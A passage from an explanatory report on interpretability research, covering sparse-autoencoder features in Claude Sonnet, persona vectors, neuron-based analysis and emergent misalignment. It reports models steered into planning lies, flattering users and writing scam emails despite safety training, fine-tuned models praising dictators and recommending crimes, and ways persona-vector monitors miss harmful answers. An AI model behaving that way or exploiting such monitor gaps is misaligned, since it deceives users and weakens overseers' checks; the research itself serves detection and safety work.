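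The sycophantic-praise feature was active on flattery, such as courtiers praising an emperor. In one test, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Sonnet normally replied that it was an old idiom. When the feature was set to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet called the user "an unmatched genius" and predicted that the saying would go down in history.

Other features concerned hidden intentions. One for secrecy was active on phrases such as "black ops". When the researchers clamped it to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet used a scratchpad, a space for thinking out loud, to plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. Another feature represented treacherous turns, in which people reveal their true goals once they have the upper hand. The texts that activated it most included one about a company that introduces advertisements after coming to dominate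 its market. The researchers say that clamping features of this kind induces the corresponding behaviour, but they give an example only for secrecy. The published evidence for treacherous turns is mostly these texts, which show that Sonnet represents the idea of such betrayals but not that it would plan one.

A feature for dialogue and assistants was active in many conversations between a user and the model. Setting it to minus two times its maximum activation made Sonnet describe itself as a person instead of an AI created by Anthropic. The researchers speculate that the feature helps represent the model's Assistant character, which later work measures with a direction called the Assistant Axis.

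Some of these interventions overrode Sonnet's safety training. It normally refused to write an email asking a stranger for money, but it wrote one requesting $1,000,000 when a scam-email feature was set to ten times its maximum. This does not show that the feature reliably indicates bad behaviour in normal use, since harm-related features can also be strongly active when the model behaves well. When Sonnet refused to explain how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was one for harmful content in general.

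### The word that the model could not forget

In a case study of deception, Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet responded that it had, but a language model cannot forget a word on request, because the word stays in the conversation and attention can still reach it.

The researchers looked at which features were active just before the model's final response. One feature, for internal conflict, was most active on texts about people facing dilemmas. Clamping it to twice its maximum activation before the response made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it could not forget information. Clamping another feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

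The case shows an advantage of learning directions without labels. Someone building a lie detector would probably have collected lies and true statements, and might not have thought to look for internal conflict. The result also shows that the feature can affect whether the model answers truthfully, but the evidence that it would help detect lies is weak. The feature was moderately active before a false answer, and increasing it produced a true one, so a monitor that treated high activation as a sign of lying would have scored the true answer as more suspicious. Testing whether the feature predicts deception would require measuring it across many true and false answers, without clamping.

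### Directions from the same few examples

To test whether a simple difference of means would have worked as well as the sparse autoencoder, the researchers chose seven features that they had steered successfully and could find quickly from one or two examples. For each feature, they computed a difference of means from the same examples, using only the last token of each example.

These directions were hard to interpret. The researchers looked at the texts that scored highest, as they had done for the features, but could not identify a common theme for any of the directions they examined this way. Two of the seven directions, those for gender bias and agreement, worked about as well for steering as the corresponding features. The other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, did not usefully change the model's output at any steering strength the researchers tried.

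The comparison favoured the SAEs in two ways. First, the researchers selected cases where the features were already known to work, so other methods could at best match them. Second, a direction computed from one or two pairs of texts also contains every other difference between those texts, such as length and topic, which would average out over hundreds of pairs. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that with more examples, ordinary methods may do as well as features or better. They think SAEs are valuable mainly because they reveal concepts nobody thought to specify. An SAE also needs to be trained only once, after which finding a feature takes only a few prompts, whereas each new probe may need its own dataset.

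### What the autoencoders missed

The features covered only part of what Sonnet represents. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. The more often a concept appeared in the training text, the more likely it was to have its own feature. It had an even chance when its frequency was roughly one over the number of working features. By this rule, finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features. The SAE may still represent a rare concept by combining features, much as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But Templeton and colleagues think the features they found are probably orders of magnitude short of a complete set. They estimate that finding every feature in every layer with current methods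 would take much more computation than training the model did.

Another limitation is that nobody has a list of Sonnet's true concepts to check the features against. The SAE is trained for accurate reconstruction and sparsity, which the researchers concede are only proxies for an interpretable account of the model. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs and probes can yield plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which the standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They recommend testing every finding against explicit alternative explanations. Clamping offers some protection, since a meaningless direction seems unlikely to make Sonnet flatter its user, but most of the millions of features haven't been tested this way.

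The SAEs also covered only the middle layer, but a model may build up a single feature across several layers. The residual stream is a running sum, so an SAE can capture everything that earlier layers contributed to a feature but not what later layers will add. Templeton and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem that they only partly avoided.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" warns that a model can represent lies without lying. It notes that features for concepts like lying are unsurprising in a model trained on many stories of betrayal, and should not by themselves change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is. It also states that the work does not show that any feature is useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

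### Do features detect concepts better than probes?

Each feature's strength is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so a linear probe could reproduce any single feature exactly wherever that feature is active. With enough labelled examples, training can also find the probe weights that best separate the two groups, using parts of the activation that the SAE discards. SAEs can therefore improve detection only by reducing the number of labels needed, by learning patterns that hold up better on new data, or by combining several features.

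*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests these possibilities on a wide range of classification tasks. It compares ordinary probes with probes trained on SAE features when examples are scarce, one class is rare, some labels are wrong, or the test data differ from the training data. The SAE probes did better on some individual datasets. But adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the most promising method for each task did not consistently improve results.

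Results for deception are similar. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares probes on the activations of Gemma-2-27B with probes on SAE features from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The probes on SAE features scored slightly lower or about the same on most datasets, which suggests that the SAE preserved the deception signal without making it easier to detect. The main exception was a set of cases involving pressure to cause harm, where SAE features improved some probes, apparently by helping to separate deception from other safety-related signals.

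SAEs are not clearly better than other methods at steering either. On the benchmark *AxBench*, even simple baselines outperform them. Researchers still train SAEs, though. Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore features, hosts the SAEs from *AxBench* along with others for recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. One collection comes from a search for features of misaligned personas. Features don't need to outperform a trained probe to be useful in such a search, because the aim is to find out what to probe for.

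### The return to neurons

SAEs became popular partly because neurons seemed unreadable. Templeton and colleagues compared random samples of features and neurons and found the neurons much harder to interpret, since they typically responded to several unrelated things. The features also didn't just duplicate neurons. For 82% of the features sampled in the smallest SAE, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3.

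In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. A neuron also has a direction, because whenever it is active it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. If neurons are interpretable, researchers can study the directions the model itself uses without training a second network to approximate them.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools, newer models, and the way neurons develop, which can make them look less coherent than they are. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", so anyone who saw only the finished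 neuron might think its triggers had nothing in common. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how much weight one gives to weak activity.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Another critic, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals is understood. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept consistently respond to others. It adds that different concepts tend to produce different levels of activity in the same neuron, with little overlap, so how strongly the neuron activates may still reveal which concept is present.

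Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provided more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions on any given token depend mostly on a small minority of strongly active neurons. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only this description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active on a passage, although the comparison passages were random text, which is usually easy to rule out. Some neurons had several unrelated functions.

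That result came from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their prediction error from rising by more than the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. Larger models may therefore use a smaller share of their neurons but take more work to understand.

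Shone and Dunlap, writing on Anthropic's alignment blog, interpreted neurons by what they add to the residual stream as well as by what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active for both John the Evangelist and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". The existing automated description of the neuron, based on the texts that activate it, does not mention the name. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which may make it easier to compare concepts between layers.

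Detection results for neurons resemble those for SAEs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons using their descriptions, their outputs and the texts that activate them, with no labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled data. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training. As with SAEs, their main attraction is that they provide a detector before anyone has collected examples of the problem.

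Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from the programme that led to the Sonnet SAEs. Its main long-term aim was to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including ways to catch misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in words. One reason for the change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to find in the text.

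## How is a persona vector extracted, and what does it measure?

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait. To find one, researchers describe the trait in words, and language models then write and grade all the examples. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and others have since applied it to many more traits, including 240 in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). Most of the evidence that the vectors work comes from steering. There is much less evidence that they can detect a trait in a model that wasn't told to display it.

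### From a description to a direction

Extracting a persona vector starts with defining the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) defines "evil" as actively seeking to harm or manipulate humans, and "sycophantic" as agreeing with the user regardless of correctness. A language model then writes the materials, which in *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao et al., 2026) were five pairs of opposing system prompts, forty questions and a scoring guide for each trait. Each pair has one prompt instructing the model to show the trait and one instructing it not to. Half of the questions are for extracting the vector and half for testing it.

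The questions give the model a chance to show the trait without telling it to. One question for "evil" asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet containing a lot of cash. One for "sycophantic" invites the model to agree that social media has made society shallower.

The model answers each question under both kinds of instruction. When told to be evil, it might recommend keeping the cash and returning the empty wallet. Another language model, the judge, grades how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100. Researchers then discard answers that don't follow their instructions. Otherwise, the "evil" group could include polite refusals, which would weaken the contrast between the two groups. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, kept a pair of answers only if the one meant to show the trait scored at least 50 and the other below 50. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also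 discarded incoherent text.

For each remaining answer x, the researchers average the model's activations at one layer over all of the answer's tokens, which gives a vector h(x). The persona vector is

v = (average of h(x) over answers with the trait) − (average of h(x) over answers without it)

A difference-of-means probe uses the same formula. As with Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes, the instruction still affects the answer's activations even though the average excludes it. Researchers usually compute a vector at several layers and keep the one that steers the model best, so they choose the layer for steering rather than detection.

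The vector also depends on which versions of the trait the questions bring out. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the evil answers into a psychologist's four categories of motive: harm as a means to an end, retaliation for wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and sadism. Wounded pride and idealism were rare throughout, which the researchers attribute partly to their prompts. A monitor based on such a vector may therefore be less sensitive to a model that does harm in the name of an ideal.

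### The projection as a monitor

To measure the trait in a new response, researchers average the response's activations into a single vector a and project it onto the persona vector:

s = a·v / ‖v‖

Sun and Zhang leave out the division by the length ‖v‖, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order.

Suppose that evil answers have an average activation of (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). The persona vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. The evil average has a projection of (3 × 4 + 4 × 5)/5 = 6.4 and the harmless average has a projection of 1.4, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 3.9. Harmless answers need not score zero, so a projection means little without a baseline. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracks how models change during further training, and uses the model's score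 before that training as the baseline to subtract.

Projections follow traits that researchers induce with prompts. Sun and Zhang built a vector for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B and had the model play six economic games with five prompts that encouraged altruism, five that encouraged self-interest, and no prompt. The altruistic prompts raised both the judge's ratings and the projections, while the selfish prompts gave about the same results as no prompt. The model may be self-interested by default, or selfishness may have its own direction, in which case a low altruism score would not reveal it. *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses system prompts that express each trait at five levels of strength and reports that persona scores rise roughly linearly with the level.

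In these tests, as in the extraction itself, an instruction produces the trait. The tests therefore show that the vector responds to the kind of instruction used to create it. They don't show that it can detect a trait that appears without any instruction, which a monitor for a deployed model has to do.

### What two models express, suppress and resist

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits covered general style and personality, the conduct of therapists and primary-school teachers, and "agentic" qualities useful for carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness. They added each vector to the model's activations at six strengths from 0 to 2.5 and had a judge score the answers.

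They sorted the traits by their baseline score without steering and by how much the score rose from no steering to the strongest steering, both averaged over the layers they tried. A trait is natural if its baseline is at least 70 and its gain is at most 10. It is steerable if its baseline is below 70 and its gain is at least 10. It is intractable if both numbers are low, or if the model doesn't produce usable examples.

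| Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist (17) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Teacher (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agentic (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

Both models express the helpful traits by default. Six of the therapist traits were natural in both models, and all six were among the seven that a psychologist who had not seen the results marked as desirable. Steering had its largest effects on traits that the models normally suppress. The exaggeration score rose the most in both models, by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b. Hallucination rose by 39 points in Qwen3-8B, and sycophancy by 33 in gpt-oss-20b. But steering gpt-oss-20b towards humour lowered its humour score by 27 points.

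"Evil" was intractable in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples needed to extract a vector. However, a vector from a less restricted version of the model raised gpt-oss-20b's evil score, so a model may represent a trait even when that trait is intractable.

The labels mostly describe how the models behave without steering. Zeng and colleagues tested a simpler rule that labels a trait natural if its baseline score is at least 70, intractable if the model refuses to write examples, and steerable otherwise. This rule gave the same label as the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. They agree partly because scores stop at 100, so a trait with a baseline of 95 can gain at most 5 points, however good its vector is. We therefore can't tell from a small gain on a natural trait whether the vector could detect that trait.

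The audit has other weaknesses. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, graded its own answers, though its scores showed similar patterns to GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits in another model. Zeng and colleagues also did not steer with random vectors of the same length, so some of the changes may come from disturbing the model rather than from the direction itself.

### Adding and subtracting traits

If traits are directions, adding their vectors should combine them. Feng and colleagues tested this with vectors for both ends of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, such as outgoing and solitary. Multiplying a vector by a larger number usually strengthened the trait. With the "outgoing" vector at strengths of −1, 0, 1 and 2, the judge's scores were 23, 45, 85 and 98. "Dependable" started at 94 and had little room to rise. "Self-interested", which conflicts with the models' safety training, rose only from 8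 to 21 at strength 2.

Feng and colleagues tested combinations of persona vectors by turning a standard personality questionnaire into scenarios and having a judge rate the steered model's behaviour in them. Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

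The ten vectors are only approximately independent. The "nervous" and "careless" vectors, for example, point in somewhat similar directions, perhaps because people often write about anxiety and inattention together. Feng and colleagues found that adding vectors still has predictable results despite such overlaps. The overlaps matter more for detection, because a careless answer would also raise the nervousness score.

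Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits, at full strength and at the same layer. They classed 64 pairs as constructive, meaning that both traits still scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. In the 67 dominant pairs, one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other fell by more than 20 points. In the 40 destructive pairs, both fell by more than 20 points. All the destructive pairs, such as evil with sarcastic and evil with sycophantic, were among the 120 pairs in which both traits were steerable.

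The destructive pairs had an average cosine of 0.24, higher than the 0.13 of the constructive ones, so the failures don't seem to come from vectors pointing in opposite directions and canceling out. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.24 add up to one about 1.6 times as long, so some of these pairs may have failed because the combined steering was too strong. Sun and Zhang found that very strong steering made answers less coherent and sometimes made the model switch between English and Chinese. Steering with the same pairs at lower strengths would help separate this effect from a real conflict between traits.

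### Words and choices in games

A judge that grades only the text could give a high score to a model that merely sounds altruistic. Games let researchers compare the model's words with its choices. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. Sun and Zhang's model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism vector at strength 3. In its explanations, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at strength −3 but almost never at strength 3, where "kind" appeared about once per answer.

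The model's words and choices matched less closely elsewhere. In the Apology Game, the model has already cost the other player $100 and chooses how much to pay in compensation. Raising the steering strength from 0 to 5 tripled the judge's altruism rating but increased the payment by only 50%. Steering away from altruism had weaker and less consistent effects, and beyond strength −2 it made the model offer more in two of the games.

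When Sun and Zhang increased the forgiveness vector, the model's answers sounded more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving. In one test, a Trust Game, the other player has already betrayed the model. Any money the model sends triples, and the other player decides how much to return. As the vector increased, the model talked more about rebuilding confidence, and the judge rated its answers as more forgiving. But it sent less money, often around $30, as a cautious sign of renewed trust. Its choices also became less forgiving in games about punishment and choosing partners.

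Adding a vector raises the projection onto it, so a monitor at the same layer would have shown a higher forgiveness score while the model's choices became less forgiving. This mismatch is understandable because the judge had selected the training examples by how forgiving they sounded. The same judge also rated the steered answers, so its high ratings partly confirm that steering reproduces the qualities the judge rates as forgiving, and the amounts of money are a more independent test.

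Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expects of other players. These changed its predictions about others more, and more reliably, than the vectors for its own altruism and forgiveness did. This partial separation is encouraging for monitoring, because a useful persona vector has to distinguish the model's own character from those of the people it describes.

### Does good steering make a good detector?

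An instruction to be evil changes a model's goals, but it may also lead the model to adopt a theatrical tone, play a villain, or represent internally that it is following an unusual instruction. The persona vector includes all of these differences, and filtering responses by score does not remove those that occur in every response that passes the filter.

In the numerical example, suppose that the first entry of the activation measures harmful intent and the second measures theatrical tone. Adding the vector (3, 4) to the activation of an ordinary answer raises both, so the judge will probably rate the answer as more evil, and the steering will appear to work. A calm, harmful answer with the activation (4, 1) has a projection of (12 + 4)/5 = 3.2, which is below the threshold of 3.9. A harmless speech for a stage villain, with the activation (1, 5), has a projection of 4.6. The monitor therefore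 flags the harmless speech and misses the harmful answer, even though the vector contains a real harm component and steering with it works.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which models had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. When the sentences contradicted each other, the models' right answers nearly always used the label "contradiction" and their wrong answers the label "entailment". A vector built from the difference between right and wrong answers therefore captured mostly a preference for one label. Steering with such a vector reduced accuracy to 44.2% on pairs where one sentence did follow from the other. One remedy is to balance the labels across the right and wrong answers. For an evil vector, this might mean including harmful answers in a calm tone and harmless ones in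 a theatrical tone.

Different directions can also produce similar changes in behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares a vector made to reduce sycophancy with vectors for certain roles. In Gemma 2 27B, which was sycophantic in 59.7% of cases, the targeted vector lowered the rate by 8.9 percentage points. Vectors for a sceptic and a judge lowered it by 9.6 and 9.3 points. Random vectors of the same strength did not lower it by more than half a point on average. The role vectors clearly affect sycophancy, but this does not mean that a model is sycophantic whenever it is not playing a sceptic.

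*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in general. Zeng and colleagues summarise its result as showing that successful steering does not imply that a vector is the unique or complete representation of a trait. Suppose, for example, that changes along some direction u have no effect on the later layers. Adding v then has the same effect on the output as adding v + u, so steering experiments cannot distinguish the two vectors. But the projection onto v + u also depends on how much of u each activation contains, which may have nothing to do with the trait, so v + u might be a much worse detector.

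Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found gaps between detecting a concept and controlling behavior when they asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Two nearly perpendicular directions each separated the real from the invented almost perfectly. Adding one of them reduced how often the model made up answers about invented things from about 70% to 40%. Adding the other, a difference of means, made the model do so more often. A third direction, built from the model's output weights for words such as "cannot", made it refuse more often but separated real from invented with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

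These directions are not persona vectors, and the difference of means was built to detect whether a question is about something real, not whether the model will make up an answer. Successful steering is only weak evidence of accurate detection, although in the same model a single direction both detected and steered the choice between two ways of formatting data.

### Detection without instructions

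Few studies have measured how well persona vectors detect traits that nobody has prompted. Nghiem and colleagues did so for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on several datasets and saved checkpoints (copies of the model) during training. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of its usable answers misaligned.

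For each model, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts the share of misaligned answers from how far the activations have moved along an evil persona vector. They then tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other training datasets, where its AUROC was 0.939. It missed 8 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (3.7%) and wrongly flagged 64 of the 251 safe ones (25.5%). This is good evidence that a vector extracted with instructions can carry information about behaviour that arises without them, but the false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If only one checkpoint in 100 were dangerous, fewer than 4% of the alarms would be correct at these error rates.

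Nghiem and colleagues did better by combining seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, openness to correction, sycophancy and confidence. Their monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. It used a random forest, which can learn complicated combinations of the seven scores. However, a simple weighted sum of the scores had an AUROC of 0.936, no better than the evil vector alone. The choice of traits also mattered, as a random forest given seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

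However, the test measures whole models. Each score is an average over 115 neutral prompts, taken at the last token before the model begins to answer. It can show that training has changed a model, but not which of its answers are harmful. Besides the persona vector, the monitor required labelled checkpoints from earlier training runs to determine how much movement was dangerous.

A monitor for individual responses would also have to work when the model is playing different characters. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracts vectors for the same traits while a model plays various personas. Both the vectors and their performance in steering and detection vary by persona. A persona vector extracted from the default Assistant may therefore become less reliable as the model moves away from that character.

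## What do persona directions show about the effects of training?

A persona vector extracted from a finished chat model does not show when the trait formed or how training changed it. Developers build such a model in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and produces a base model, which continues documents but has no fixed character. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate examples of good answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training strengthens those that receive a high reward, for example because a program confirms that a maths solution is correct.

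Comparing persona directions across training stages suggests that traits form very early and that later training can bring out unwanted ones. It is less clear whether developers can use the directions to detect unwanted traits early enough to act.

### Traits that form early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with many released checkpoints. They used 17 checkpoints, taken after between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens of training. Base models are not trained to follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex as, for example, malicious or kind, and had the model continue sentences about what Alex would do in various situations.

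The researchers could first compute usable vectors after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. The model may have represented the traits earlier, but they could not compute vectors while its text was incoherent or did not express the traits. Steering towards evil reached its full effect almost immediately, while steering towards humour still had little effect by the end of pretraining. At each checkpoint, the real vectors changed the traits 3 to 10 times as much as vectors of the same length that were random or computed from shuffled labels.

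Vectors from these early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, though vectors from later checkpoints generally worked better. The researchers then steered the model saved after each later training stage. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the steering effect only for impoliteness. Preference optimisation weakened it for evil and sycophancy, and reinforcement learning reduced those two effects only slightly further. Later training therefore seems to make the model respond less to these directions without erasing them. These results do not show that the finished model uses the directions in its ordinary answers.

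The main results held for a second open model, Apertus-8B, whose earliest released checkpoint is from 1.4% of the way through pretraining. One exception that matters for safety is that evil vectors from checkpoints before the 13-trillion-token mark, out of 15 trillion training tokens, had almost no effect on the model's chat version.

### Why an early vector can still steer

The earliest OLMo-3 vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. A push of length L along the early vector moves the activation 0.3L along the final one. To make the finished model more evil, the researchers used a push 55% as long as a typical activation, so about 17% of a typical activation's length would lie along the final direction, which may well be enough to change the output.

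The rest of the push is perpendicular to the final vector. It might have no effect on later layers, or it might produce another version of the trait. Some evidence supports the second possibility. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted evil vectors from dialogues and from stories. Their cosines with the original kind were all below 0.5, yet each made the model more evil. The original vector produced more retaliation for wounded pride, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism.

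A low cosine is a bigger problem for reading a trait than for steering. If an activation has a component a along the final vector and b along the perpendicular part of the early one, its projection on the early vector is

0.3a + 0.95b

If a and b vary independently and by the same amount, a accounts for only 9% of the variance in this score. An early vector could therefore steer the finished model, which is the only use the study tested, and still be a poor detector of the trait as that model represents it.

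### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples can cause broad misbehaviour. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of character who would write insecure code without being asked to.

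In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for that character inside GPT-4o. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and generated correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned. For example, after training on bad car advice, it told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

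The team then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle of the model. They used 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers to compare each feature's average strength before and after fine-tuning. They took 1,000 candidates from the features that rose most and steered the original model with each one, looking for those that made it misaligned while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

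The strongest of the ten selected features, called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

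Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the model many characters, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a malicious character because this makes those answers more likely. The model then picks up the character's other habits too. Reasoning models provide some independent support. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

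The misalignment was easy to reverse in this experiment. After 35 steps of training on secure code, only 0.1% of the misaligned model's answers were still misaligned. This result calls for caution, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found almost immediate recovery at first, but a difference in response length between its datasets largely explained it. After the correction for length, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

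### Do different models share a direction?

If fine-tuning strengthens a character that already exists, different kinds of bad data should move a model in similar directions. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). As Drake and Eberstadt describe in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training small additions to them. They used a difference of means to find a misalignment direction in one fine-tuned model. They added it to the original model to test whether it could cause misalignment, and removed it from the first fine-tuned model and two others to test whether the fine-tuned models shared it. The models had converged on nearly the same direction, and removing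 it suppressed misalignment across them.

Nadaf later measured a similarity of 0.90 between the directions of separately trained versions of the same model, against 0.11 for a chance baseline. He also looked for the shared structure in the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave it identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. For each of four subjects, he kept the four directions that best captured the difference in activations between the two prompts. The sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

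Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, which is good evidence that they can cause misalignment. The removal result is harder to interpret, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which may partly explain why it didn't become misaligned.

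Other 2026 studies examined which parts of a model produce the effect. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three kinds of harmful advice. They ranked its attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step, by how far each moved the original model's activations towards misalignment. Three of the top five were the same in all three models. Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with that of the original model's heads reduced misalignment:

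| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These percentages come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The medical model generated all the example answers used to find the directions, which may have made the three models look more alike.

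Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the OpenAI analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to bypass safety training, and weakened features for refusal and for the assistant's identity. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. But only about 20% of the features they selected as likely causes produced misaligned answers under steering, and how much a feature had strengthened during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered. A large shift along a direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction caused the new behaviour.

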